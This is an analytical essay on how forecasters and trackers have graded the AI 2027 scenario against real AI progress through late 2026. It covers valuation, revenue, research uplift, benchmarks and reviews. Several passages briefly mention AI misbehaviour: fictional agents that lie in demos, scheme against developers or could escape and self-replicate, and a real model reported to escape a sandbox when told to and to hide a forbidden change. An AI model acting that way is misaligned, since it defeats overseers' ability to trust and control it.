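The participants used different prices. One reader cited a list of official valuations with OpenAI at $852 billion. Others cited secondary markets, where investors trade private shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $1 trillion there. If the scenario's valuation grows smoothly from $500 billion in late June 2025 to $1 trillion in April 2026, it reaches $852 billion in late January 2026.

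| Valuation used | Date of grading | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | October 2025 | 0.44x |
| $852 billion | Mid-May 2026 | 0.73x |
| $1 trillion | Mid-May 2026 | 0.90x |
| $1 trillion, if unchanged since May | Mid-August 2026 | 0.73x |

The last row is hypothetical. A private company's official value stays fixed between funding rounds and then jumps, so its pace falls every month until the next round. A grader who waits for the round gets a much better result than one who grades the week before. Valuation was therefore part of the evidence for the higher August score, but it was weaker evidence of a real change in speed than its doubled grade suggests.

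Revenue is more persuasive because companies collect it continuously. Lifland wrote in May that revenue was further ahead of AI 2027's forecast than in February.

### The misses they admit

The authors say their biggest prediction error was on public salience, meaning how much the public cares about AI. The survey they tracked showed no progress. AI seemed to them much more salient than a year before, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure.

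A forum reader objected that the authors had based their impression on the sort of people who react to AI news, while most of the public had ignored or dismissed a major AI hacking incident that summer. One of the authors agreed that, without other information, people should trust the metric over his impression. That is the right rule for a scorecard, because graders who can replace measures after seeing the results will tend to replace the unfavorable ones.

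He also relayed a better objection to counting salience, that AI capabilities don't advance faster or slower because the public notices them. Salience therefore belongs in a grade of the whole scenario but not in an extrapolation to the Automated Coder. Leaving it out could change the average a lot. If six equally weighted categories averaged 75% and salience scored zero, the other five would average 90%. The authors kept salience in their tracking, although dropping it would have made their timelines look shorter.

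The authors found the early 2026 section of the scenario, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. They aren't experts on China, but think they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and prioritized acquiring compute. Two smaller claims held up better. AI 2027 predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind, and the authors put the gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Another copy of the same post gives four months and adds that the index may understate the gap. The authors still consider 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of the world's compute, but say they don't have a great sense of the true number, so this claim is unrefuted rather than confirmed.

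The praise for "Coding Automation" is too generous. The section's central claim is that AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and the authors graded themselves lower on uplift than on any other capability measure.

The last miss is security. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached SL3, which should stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not qualify because they were not yet secure against AI agents, though they might do better if the standard covered only the theft of model weights. Weaker security than the scenario depicts does not make it less plausible, because its plot includes China stealing OpenBrain's model.

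The headline figure of 70–90% excludes both the failed nationalisation in China and the security shortfall, so most of the section that the authors considered a miss did not affect it.

### How Kokotajlo uses the grade

Kokotajlo uses the grade as another forecasting method alongside the team's model. He expects the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%.

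Both dates imply the same point in the scenario. Mid-2027 is about 27 months after April 2025, and 75% of 27 is about 20. Early 2028 is about 33 or 34 months after April 2025, and 60% of that is also about 20. He therefore places the Automated Coder around December 2026 in the scenario. That is three months before the Superhuman Coder, which makes sense because the Automated Coder is the weaker milestone.

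| Pace | Automated Coder, month 20 of the scenario | Superhuman Coder, month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | January 2028 | June 2028 |
| 65% | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 70% | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | June 2027 | October 2027 |
| 90% | February 2027 | May 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used the same method in April and estimated that a pace of 65% would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, but placing that milestone at month 20 of the scenario gives October 2027. Either the authors had placed it at least six weeks later, or the April date included the slowdown in compute that they had allowed for in February. The Automated Coder isn't in AI 2027, so the authors have to choose where it belongs in the story. At a 75% pace, moving it by one month in the scenario moves the forecast by about 1.3 months.

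Because of the grade, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder forecast only one month earlier. His median after all adjustments was November 2027, so the model alone must have given about December. The grade pointed to June, six months earlier than the model. Lifland (median January 2030) and Halstead (January 2029) don't list the grade among their reasons for adjusting the model.

### Is the grade independent evidence?

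Kokotajlo was struck that the grade roughly agreed with three other methods, which start from coding uplift, company revenue and time horizons. This agreement is impressive only if the methods could easily have given different results.

These methods share much of their data. The regrade also uses uplift and revenue, and the February grade included time horizons. If revenue grows faster than expected, both the revenue method and the grade of AI 2027 will give an earlier date, so the same evidence is counted twice. The same people also estimate uplift for both the scenario grade and the model. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the model's parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of a simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

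The agreement is also looser than it sounds. That simple model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's values, uplift is 2x now, the doubling time is five months and the Automated Coder arrives at 20x. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028, almost a year after the date from the 75% grade. The fuller model gives earlier dates because it lets AI speed up its own development.

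Also, the grade can correct only the scenario's speed, not the shape of its predicted path. The 20 months to an Automated Coder come from the authors' views in early 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates.

However, AI 2027 has one advantage over the newer methods because its numbers were public in April 2025. The authors can choose which predictions to count, but they can't adjust them to fit what happened. Revenue and benchmark scores also come from outside the team. The grade is therefore partly independent evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but it is hardly independent evidence of how much progress remains, so a one-month adjustment seems sensible.

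In August the authors clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, whereas the grade measures what companies actually did. If AI companies deliberately slowed down, the grade would fall even if what was feasible hadn't changed, and Kokotajlo would have to correct for that before using the grade.

### The November comparison and the marks for the end of 2026

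Going by a list of AI Futures Project posts, the authors published no further item-by-item grading up to 18 November 2026. But on 10 November they compared one measure with the scenario, and the result was very different from August's.

The update was prompted by a 5 November report from METR, whose researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI and placed it five months ahead of AI 2027. Being five months ahead in month 19 means moving at about 1.26x the scenario's pace. In August, uplift had been far behind the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of the team's August model, which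 was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

This evidence changed the forecasts far more than the grade had. A stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. All the update's authors now expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this somewhat less than 50% likely. He also thought many people were only now making updates they should have made months before.

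The comparison deserves caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much", and reports criticism of METR's reliance on the company's cooperation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's own reservations. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But the figure could also be too low if further automation speeds up research again.

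AI 2027 has four main marks for the end of 2026 that the authors have yet to grade:

| Measure | Level in AI 2027 | Latest comparable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $55 billion | About $60 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined in May |
| Valuation of the leading company | $2.5 trillion | Just over $1 trillion on secondary markets in May |
| Uplift to AI software research | 1.9x | About 2.4x at Anthropic, converted from the November estimate |
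| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks | Disputed, with slower growth in real work at OpenAI |

The revenue prediction looks safest. If two companies together had $60 billion in May, the larger had at least $30 billion, which is more than the roughly $27 billion that smooth growth in the scenario would have required by then. The authors assume the leading company's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. At the lower rate, it would pass $55 billion by early October at the latest.

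The valuation target is harder to reach, because the spring valuation of $1 trillion would have to grow two and a half times by December. The target also has two versions, since Lifland noticed in May that AI 2027 seemed to depict $3 trillion for December. The valuation may become easier to measure, because Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public, and listed companies have a daily market price.

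Uplift is the easiest prediction to misgrade because AI 2027 and METR's report both contain a 1.9x figure. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8x). This figure covers progress from all causes. AI 2027's 1.9x covers software research alone, which the scenario says accounts for about half of progress, so it amounts to only about 1.45x overall. The authors' overall estimate of 1.7x is higher, and is equivalent to a software uplift of about 2.4x.

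At the low end of METR's range, if Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, the software uplift is about 1.5x, the level AI 2027 gave for early 2026. At the high end, the uplift is above 4x. A grader who uses only the central estimate will report an early arrival, but the evidence is also consistent with one more than half a year late.

The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, and AI 2027 uses a different measure from individual productivity.

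Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compared the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic had written in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

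The time horizon is the least settled. It has to double about nine times in 21 months, or once every ten weeks, to get from 15 minutes in March 2025 to three working weeks by December 2026. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI 2027 greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that the 80% horizon on work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario depicts. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

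His data alone can't show that the prediction failed, because AI 2027 forecast horizons on the kind of task METR uses. But they would make a pass less meaningful, since the scenario uses long horizons to explain why AIs can take over a company's research. Ideally, a grader would report both kinds of horizon and decide before December whether to use the three-week curve or the newer one that reaches a year.

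## Reading forum checks and item-by-item trackers

Readers on the forum LessWrong were grading AI 2027 months before its authors did. The most favourable of these early checks, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was posted at the start of October. It concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months".

This verdict rests mainly on two benchmark scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, scored 62% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, where AI 2027 had predicted 65%. It scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, where AI 2027 had predicted 85%, though that result came from several parallel attempts at each problem. Both scores were three points short, so neither prediction had strictly come true by the end of September. On 3 October, Agent S3, which the company Simular built on GPT-5, scored 70% on OSWorld, and the author added that result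 to the post.

The author was more generous with claims that have no score. In AI 2027, agents order burritos on DoorDash. Real agents could not yet do that, but they could buy things on Shopify and Etsy, and the author counted this as "panning out". The author also called Agent-0, the scenario's model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, increasingly plausible because an experimental OpenAI model had solved all 12 problems in a university programming contest. That result is evidence of ability, but the prediction was about training compute, and the author admitted that the model might have used less than 10²⁷ FLOP.

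### The OSWorld grade

A reader, Aaron Staley, pointed out that the post had used the wrong test. AI 2027's prediction was for the original OSWorld, but the new scores were for OSWorld-Verified, a successor that fixed bugs. Staley noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the original and 36% on the new version, which suggested that the new one was easier. He put the best score on the original at about 56%, which made progress about 46% slower than predicted.

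The post's author corrected the text but defended the comparison, saying that OpenAI's Operator had instead scored lower on the new version (31%) than on the original (38%), and that skilled humans score around 70% on both. Staley questioned whether anyone had retested humans on the new version, since the published figure of 72% came from the original. But after looking at another agent's results on both versions, he withdrew his claim that progress was obviously slower.

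Neither of them mentioned that the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests. Operator scores ten points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original and five points lower on the new version, so no fixed correction converts one set of scores into the other. The tests are therefore less interchangeable than the author suggests, even if they are equally difficult on average.

The pace formula from the February grading shows how much this matters. The table assumes AI 2027's score rises in a straight line from 38% on 3 April to 65% at the end of August, then to 80% at the end of April 2026. The August date comes from an AI 2027 co-author's reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the forum review from July 2025. He said each number referred to the end of its period, apologised for never having made that clear, and accepted that the middle was also a natural reading.

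| Date in 2025 | Best score used | Version of the test | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 45% | Original | 0.4x |
| Early October | 56%, Staley's estimate | Original | 0.5x |
| 29 September | 61%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (before rounding up) | Verified | 0.7x |
| 3 October | 70%, Agent S3 | Verified | 1.3x |
| End of December | 73%, the figure Epoch AI reports | As reported | 1.0x |

Within one week of autumn 2025, a grader could have defended any pace between 0.5x and 1.3x. Reaching 1.3x requires counting Agent S3, which makes ten attempts at each task and picks the best. The starting score matters much less for OSWorld than it did for SWE-bench Verified, because AI 2027 predicted a large rise on OSWorld, of 27 points. Starting from Operator's 31% instead of 38% changes the 29 September result by about 0.02x.

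The verdict also depended heavily on when the check was made. In July the best score had risen by only seven points since April, and the July review suggested that milestones might take twice as long as predicted, which would put self-improving AI in 2029. Less than three months later, scores on the same benchmark implied a delay of weeks. In late October a small company called AGI, Inc. claimed 76%, which would have put progress well ahead of the forecast, but the benchmark's leaderboard listed the result and then removed it. Scores jump when companies release models, so progress will usually look slower in a check made between releases than in one made just after a release.

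The best single grade for AI 2027's OSWorld forecast is probably the one for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at that point as 72.6%, and a straight line between AI 2027's two predictions gives 72.5%. If the old and new versions of OSWorld count as one test, this was among the scenario's most accurate numerical forecasts. One reader had warned in July that OSWorld scores might never go much above 70%, because the test grades tasks on live websites against fixed answers.

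"Human level" is not a usable standard for this benchmark, because Kokotajlo and colleagues put a typical skilled non-expert at 70% in one footnote and equate a skilled non-expert with 80% in another.

### A forecast a few months ahead

Several commenters thought the October post praised the authors for an easy success. One argued that their predictions for 2025, made that spring, had not seemed radical, and that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have made much larger errors. Another, who accepted the label of sceptic, agreed, and expected events to diverge from the scenario only at the start of 2027, when Agent-2 appears and, on this commenter's reading, AI research no longer needs human input.

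The objection is right that the 2025 results give little reason to prefer one side, because people who disagree strongly about 2027 expected much the same from 2025. But the predictions were not equally easy. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for OSWorld at the end of 2025 was 60%. AI 2027 predicted a higher score four months earlier and was closer to the actual result. Both forecasts were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The survey provides the rival forecasts of the same scores that the post's author had wanted for comparison.

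The commenters also disagreed about what a month's delay means. AI 2027 allowed about five months for the August scores, so a one-month delay is roughly 20–25% more time. The post's author calculated that events placed in January 2027 would move to June 2027 if progress were 25% slower, and to August if it were 33% slower. Staley considered 33% the minimum and thought it significant, because it turns two years into nearly three. For extrapolation, this percentage matters more than whether the delay so far is "weeks, not months".

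Some lateness is to be expected because the team wrote the scenario partly by repeatedly choosing what seemed most likely to happen next. A step can't take less than zero time, so it can finish only a little early, but it can finish very late. A chain of most-likely steps therefore tends to finish earlier than reality will. One commenter compared the method to generating an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The single most likely image is completely black, but almost every image generated is about 49% white. A co-author replied that the team had not sampled so mechanically and had also tried to make the whole trajectory plausible. The method would explain a modest delay, but the same delay could also occur because the forecasters were wrong about what comes next.

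### How the AI 2027 Tracker works

The AI 2027 Tracker is a website that grades the scenario claim by claim. One person in Hamburg, with no connection to the scenario's authors, runs it and hopes it will create urgency about AI safety. The site covers 53 claims from the scenario, each on its own page with the original wording, evidence for and against, the reasoning behind its status, links to primary sources, and what would change the status.

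Each claim has one of six labels: confirmed, ahead, on track, behind, emerging or not yet testable. AI agents search for new evidence and draft updates, at first monthly and now weekly. The author approves every label change and requires explicit evidence for any label beyond "emerging". Where possible, the author also checks labels against outside sources such as company finances, METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's own grading.

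This is more open than most gradings of AI 2027. A reader who disagrees with a label can find the evidence behind it and see when it changed, which isn't possible with a single blog post. Its weakness is that one person decides every label after reading an AI agent's draft. An agent looking for evidence about a prediction will usually find something that resembles it, and most of the work is deciding whether the resemblance is close enough. Having a second person label the same evidence without seeing the existing labels would show how much the results depend on the author's judgement. So far, the author has checked the labels by inviting forum readers to point out any that seem too generous or too harsh.

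The tracker also has no label for a failed prediction. By the end of August 2025, the claim that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was false, and later progress could not make it true. The tracker's lowest label for such a claim is "behind", which suggests it could still come true. By mid-2026, the tracker's author thought models had plausibly passed 85%, some 10 to 12 months late, and described the 65% target on OSWorld as "basically confirmed, just late". If predictions that are met late count as "confirmed", the tracker no longer tests their dates, and the total will tend to rise as long as AI improves, whether or not the forecast was good.

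### 51%, 61% or 87%

In April 2026 the tracker had these counts:

| Label | Favourable to AI 2027? | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Yes | 14 |
| Ahead | Yes | 3 |
| On track | Yes | 10 |
| Behind | No | 4 |
| Emerging | Undecided | 13 |
| Not yet testable | Undecided | 9 |

The author's headline adds the first three rows, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. The same 27 claims produce very different percentages depending on what they are divided by:

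| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Confirmed only, out of all claims | 14 of 53 = 26% |
| Favourable labels, out of all claims | 27 of 53 = 51% |
| Favourable labels, without the nine that are not yet testable | 27 of 44 = 61% |
| Favourable labels, without "emerging" claims either | 27 of 31 = 87% |

The 51% is too low as a measure of accuracy because it already counts claims about late 2027 against the scenario. The 87% is too high because it leaves out the 13 emerging claims, which probably have mixed evidence. The confirmed share of testable claims would stay at 61% if all 13 eventually failed and rise to 91% if all 13 succeeded. That range is a fairer summary than any one of the percentages, though it still assumes that the other labels are correct.

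"On track" is itself a forecast that a claim will come true on time. The ten claims with that label may not do so, and the firmest result in the April table is that 14 claims had come true and four were late.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 forecasts, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. But here the forecasters fix the list before the year begins, every prediction comes due, and a third are graded as misses, so the choice of scoring method changes the result by only nine points.

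The tracker's 51% is a share of claims, while the 65% from the February grading by Lifland and Kokotajlo is a speed relative to the scenario, although the tracker's author described the two as directionally in line. If everything happened at 65% of the scenario's pace, almost every dated claim that wasn't already true in April 2025 would come true late, and a strict grader would mark nearly all of them "behind". Only four had that label. The tracker's results are closer to Lifland and Kokotajlo's other finding, that most qualitative claims were on pace, but this is weak confirmation because the tracker uses their grading as a reference.

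### Did the risks arrive first?

The tracker's main thesis is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In April its author wrote that most capability predictions were behind schedule, while predictions about safety, security and governance were coming true early.

The tracker's counts are hard to reconcile with this. Only four claims of any kind are labelled "behind", so if most of the capability claims had that label, the list could contain at most seven capability claims. AI 2027 makes at least eight for 2025 and 2026 alone: five benchmark scores, two figures for training compute and the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Unless the tracker merges several of these, some of the late ones must have a milder label, such as "emerging".

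By mid-2026 the tracker's author had narrowed the claim, agreeing on the forum that some headline benchmarks and revenue looked broadly on time or better. The remaining problems were that SWE-bench Verified had been late, nobody had published a clean RE-Bench score of 1.3, and no public evidence clearly showed a 1.5x speed-up of AI research. Training compute also looked well below the scenario's path, although the largest run isn't due to finish until 2027.

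Two of the four are cases of missing evidence. The author found METR's time horizons very encouraging but would not accept them in place of the RE-Bench score, and thought the signs that AI helps AI companies were strong but not clean enough. Both standards are strict and reasonable. METR's November assessment has since implied a larger uplift than the scenario's, but its evidence is partly redacted.

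The tracker's author was less strict with the main example of a risk arriving early. Anthropic's security testers reported that Claude Mythos Preview had, without human help, found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers). The author matched this to Agent-2 in the scenario's early 2027 and concluded that it had happened about a year early.

But that is only one of several possible matches. AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as a good hacker in late 2025 and predicts that in early 2026 AI will match a top professional team on Cybench, scoring 85%. Agent-2, in February 2027, is a little worse than the best human hackers, and officials are impressed mainly because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Mythos resembles Agent-2 in the scale of its search. If Agent-2 is the right comparison, Mythos was about ten months early. If the Cybench prediction is, Mythos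 was roughly on time. Epoch AI gives the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 as 82%, close to AI 2027's figure for early 2026 and 20 points above the survey's median forecast.

A more basic problem with the example is that finding software flaws is itself a capability. AI 2027 explains that the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and the tracker's author gives almost the same explanation for Mythos. So although some benchmark scores were late, the capability that produced the risk was not. Filing hacking under "risks" and coding scores under "capabilities" creates part of the pattern that the thesis is meant to explain.

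The author's other example is the Pentagon. FutureSearch notes in its retrospective on the scenario that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. AI 2027 originally said such contracts would begin in late 2026, more than a year later. In the current wording the department scales them up, so a first contract in 2025 is only the starting point, and a grader needs to say which version a label refers to. FutureSearch quotes the current wording but places it in the early 2026 section, although the page has it under late 2026. A defence contract is also a weak example of a risk that came before the capability behind it, since a government can buy AI services without waiting for a dangerous model.

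A second scorecard, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, reaches a similar conclusion from different grades. It puts safety problems 12 to 18 months ahead of the scenario, capabilities "roughly on track", and the public and political response more than 12 months behind. The two graders agree that risks came early but disagree about capabilities. Political response, normally part of governance, is graded as late in this scorecard and is mostly absent from the other's summary.

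How early the safety problems appeared again depends on which event in the scenario they are compared with. Agent-4, which schemes against its developers, appears late in 2027, but Agent-1 already lies in "a few rigged demos" in late 2025. A real model that deceives its testers in an artificial experiment is far ahead of schedule compared with Agent-4 but on schedule compared with Agent-1.

The evidence supports only a narrower version of the thesis. By spring 2026, AI systems could find serious software flaws in large numbers, while nobody outside the companies could confirm that AI had sped up AI research by half. That is useful to anyone planning defences, but it doesn't show that risks in general run ahead of capabilities. AI 2027 also made risk and governance predictions, about theft by China, nationalisation and mass protest, and none of these events had happened ahead of schedule.

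### What a count of claims hides

A tally gives each claim the same weight. The 50% speed-up of AI research is one of 53 claims, so it counts for about 2% of the total, the same as any claim the scenario makes in passing. The tracker's author calls the speed-up "the big one" and has described the feedback loop in AI research as the most important prediction of all. The tracker could show favourable labels for the other 52 claims even if the scenario had failed on this one.

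Claims also depend on each other, so a score can change with how finely a grader splits them. AI 2027 makes at least four claims about nationalisation in China, from the merger of AI research to the share of new chips that goes to one site, and all of them follow from one decision by the Chinese leadership. If the leadership never makes that decision, a grader who lists four claims instead of one records four failures instead of one. Adding three failures to the tracker's 44 testable claims would lower its score from 61% to 57%.

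Claims that were already true at the start raise the total. The July review criticised a May 2025 tracker for reporting "100% accuracy" when the claims it had resolved were obvious, very general, or already true of existing products. If five of the 14 confirmed claims in the April count were of this kind, removing them would lower the confirmed share from 26% to 19%, but the 87% only to 85%. The higher percentage is therefore a poor way to detect easy claims.

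The grader also chooses what counts as a claim. The July review graded two benchmark predictions and found the scenario behind, the October post graded a handful of passages and found it nearly on time, and the tracker lists 53 claims from the same text. None of these lists is wrong, but a grader who has read the news will more easily notice sentences that resemble it. The grader behind a two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the future of AI, describes the opposite bias, in which scorecards favour numbers over strategic claims that may matter more, because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade.

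AI 2027 could have prevented much of this by including a numbered list of claims, with dates and resolution criteria, alongside the story. Without one, a reader can test a tally by choosing ten important claims before looking at the labels, then checking how those ten did.

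## Reading the reviews by FutureSearch and Second Thoughts

FutureSearch, a commercial forecasting firm, reviewed AI 2027 in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The newsletter Second Thoughts reviewed it in spring 2026. None of the reviews gives an overall score, but a reader can get a verdict from each by finding the claim the reviewer treats as decisive, checking it against the scenario's wording and date, and seeing how far the reviewer's own forecast moved.

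FutureSearch was the most cautious contributor to AI 2027's timelines forecast. On launch day, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, explained why they expected the Superhuman Coder later than the other contributors did. They argued that AI research depends on experiments that take weeks or months, and on knowledge of the organisation that runs them. They also noted that leading companies, especially OpenAI, talked more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. A slower timeline would also give the US government more time to intervene. The AI 2027 team had left intervention out for the sake of the story, but Schwarz and his colleagues thought it might matter most. Because FutureSearch published these reasons before the evidence came in, its later reviews are easier to judge.

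### October 2025: one company out of five

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) responded to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just argued on a podcast that getting agents to work properly would take about a decade. Schwarz thought Karpathy's argument was better for experts. He offered his own as an outside view, asking which practical problems would slow a takeoff regardless of how AI itself improved.

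He then checked whether the leading companies were using AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic was, and it used its coding agent, Claude Code, heavily in-house. OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumer products, though it had also built a coding agent, Codex. Google DeepMind had not changed course, and xAI and Meta were busy with products such as companion chatbots. Schwarz called this "(light) evidence" that a takeoff driven by AI research would take much longer than in AI 2027.

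But the scenario needs only one such company. In its late 2025 section, OpenBrain focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research, and its rivals are some months behind. One company out of five in October 2025 closely matches that passage, so on wording and date the finding counts in the scenario's favour. Schwarz drew the opposite conclusion because the company was Anthropic, which he considered the most safety-conscious of the five and likely to slow down at certain levels of risk. He also thought Google was too large, slow and regulated to act as OpenBrain does. Both are predictions about later behaviour, which he could not test by surveying the companies.

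The survey also measured something easier to observe than what the original objection was about. Schwarz and his colleagues had doubted that companies would put most of their resources into AI for internal use. Outsiders can see which products a company launches, but not how it divides its computing power. A consumer business also doesn't rule out a research push. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leading company's revenue pays for its automated researchers.

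METR's November 2026 assessment found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that Schwarz had singled out. He picked the right company, but the result fits the scenario better than it fits his conclusion.

He also cited, as light evidence, that the other forecasters' timelines had lengthened since April. He warned that he had picked the quotations and that they referred to different milestones. A colleague's change of mind is also weak evidence about AI, particularly when one of Kokotajlo's two stated reasons was an improved model.

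Schwarz also overstated the original disagreement. He wrote that FutureSearch had expected Superhuman Coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Counting from April 2025, FutureSearch's median of 2033 was roughly eight years away, compared with three years for Jurkovic and five for Lifland. That is about 2.7 times Jurkovic's estimate but only 1.6 times Lifland's.

### April 2026: testing the parallels

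Six months later the tone was different. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the reviewer recalled finding the scenario far-fetched a year earlier and now saw an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. The reviewer also admitted that a story is hard to score, because nobody can measure how many of its details were right, and instead set passages from it beside the news. Some of the matches are much closer than others:

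| Passage in AI 2027, as FutureSearch presents it | Date in the scenario | Real event | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI safety sympathizers" lose their roles or their jobs | May 2027 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk, February 2026 | Similar theme, different event |
| Learning to code also makes Agent-1 a good hacker | Late 2025 | Anthropic reports on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Close match in mechanism |
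| The company keeps its model internal and few people know about it | January 2027 | Anthropic gives Mythos to about 40 organisations, April 2026 | Partial |
| Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped | January 2027 | Mythos has not reached this level, in the reviewer's own judgement | No match yet |

The first match is the loosest. In February 2026 Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally given to firms connected to foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A federal judge then blocked the designation, calling it illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The reviewer sees the same political logic as in AI 2027, with officials treating a commitment to safety as disloyalty.

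The resemblance is real, but the passage is about individual employees whose company fears they might become whistleblowers. The actual dispute was between a company and the government over what the government could do with the company's product, and the reviewer names nobody who lost a job for caring about safety. If the dispute counted as the predicted event, it came in month 10 instead of month 25. That is 2.5 times the predicted pace, far above any the authors have measured for AI itself. It makes more sense to credit AI 2027 with anticipating a theme than with predicting this event.

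The reviewer also notes that OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic refused, is more like OpenBrain in its friendly relations with the government. The review therefore compares OpenBrain with Anthropic in the passages about hacking and release, and with OpenAI in the passage about defence contracts, which makes matches easier to find.

Another parallel is the threat to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry. In AI 2027, the government threatens to use it to consolidate AI resources. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in reality, but it wanted the company to remove safety guardrails.

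The government's role could count against the scenario. In 2025, Schwarz and colleagues pointed out that in AI 2027 the government gets significantly involved only once AI is already extremely capable and dangerous, and they expected earlier intervention to slow development. A public fight in February 2026 is early intervention, so it supports their objection at least as much as it supports the scenario. The April reviewer accepts that the friction is real but doubts that it will slow development much.

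### Hacking, release and China

The hacking passage is the strongest parallel because it names a specific cause of Agent-1's skill, its training in coding and web browsing. FutureSearch quotes Anthropic's testers, who reported that Mythos's hacking abilities had "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Mythos report largely answered how well AIs could hack on their own, a question Lifland and Kokotajlo had left open in February.

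The timing again depends on which fictional model Mythos is compared with. The pace is 0.75x if Mythos is matched with Agent-1 (the scenario's month 9 arriving in month 12) and 1.8x if it is matched with Agent-2 (month 22 arriving in month 12). The reviewer quotes passages about both models and doesn't choose between them.

The passage about release fits less well. The scenario's company keeps its model internal and limits knowledge of it to a small group. Anthropic also withheld Mythos from the public, but it gave outside organisations access for defensive security work and published an evaluation. The reviewer calls it lucky that Anthropic published as much as it did.

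This parallel is still informative because in February one of the AI 2027 authors had agreed with a reader that the gap between internal and public models had become much shorter than the story implied. Mythos brought the gap closer to the one in the story. The head of Anthropic's testing team estimated that competitors could develop similar capabilities within six to eighteen months. That range overlaps with OpenBrain's three-to-nine-month lead in the scenario and is much longer than the zero to two months the authors had found. It is one employee's estimate of his own company's lead, so it deserves some caution.

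The last row of the table is not yet a parallel. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos escaped a restricted environment after researchers told it to try, and in another test it hid a change it should not have made. Agent-2 could also have spread and survived on its own. The reviewer finds it easy to imagine a model being caught trying that by January 2027, but that is a forecast and should not count as a hit.

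The reviewer found only one part of the story missing, which was China's. The reviewer took this as evidence against a major Chinese role, but allowed that China might be doing things outsiders didn't know about. This was weak evidence in April 2026, because AI 2027 sets its chapter on China's awakening in the middle of that year. The authors' August regrade found no sign of nationalisation, which is much stronger evidence that the forecast missed.

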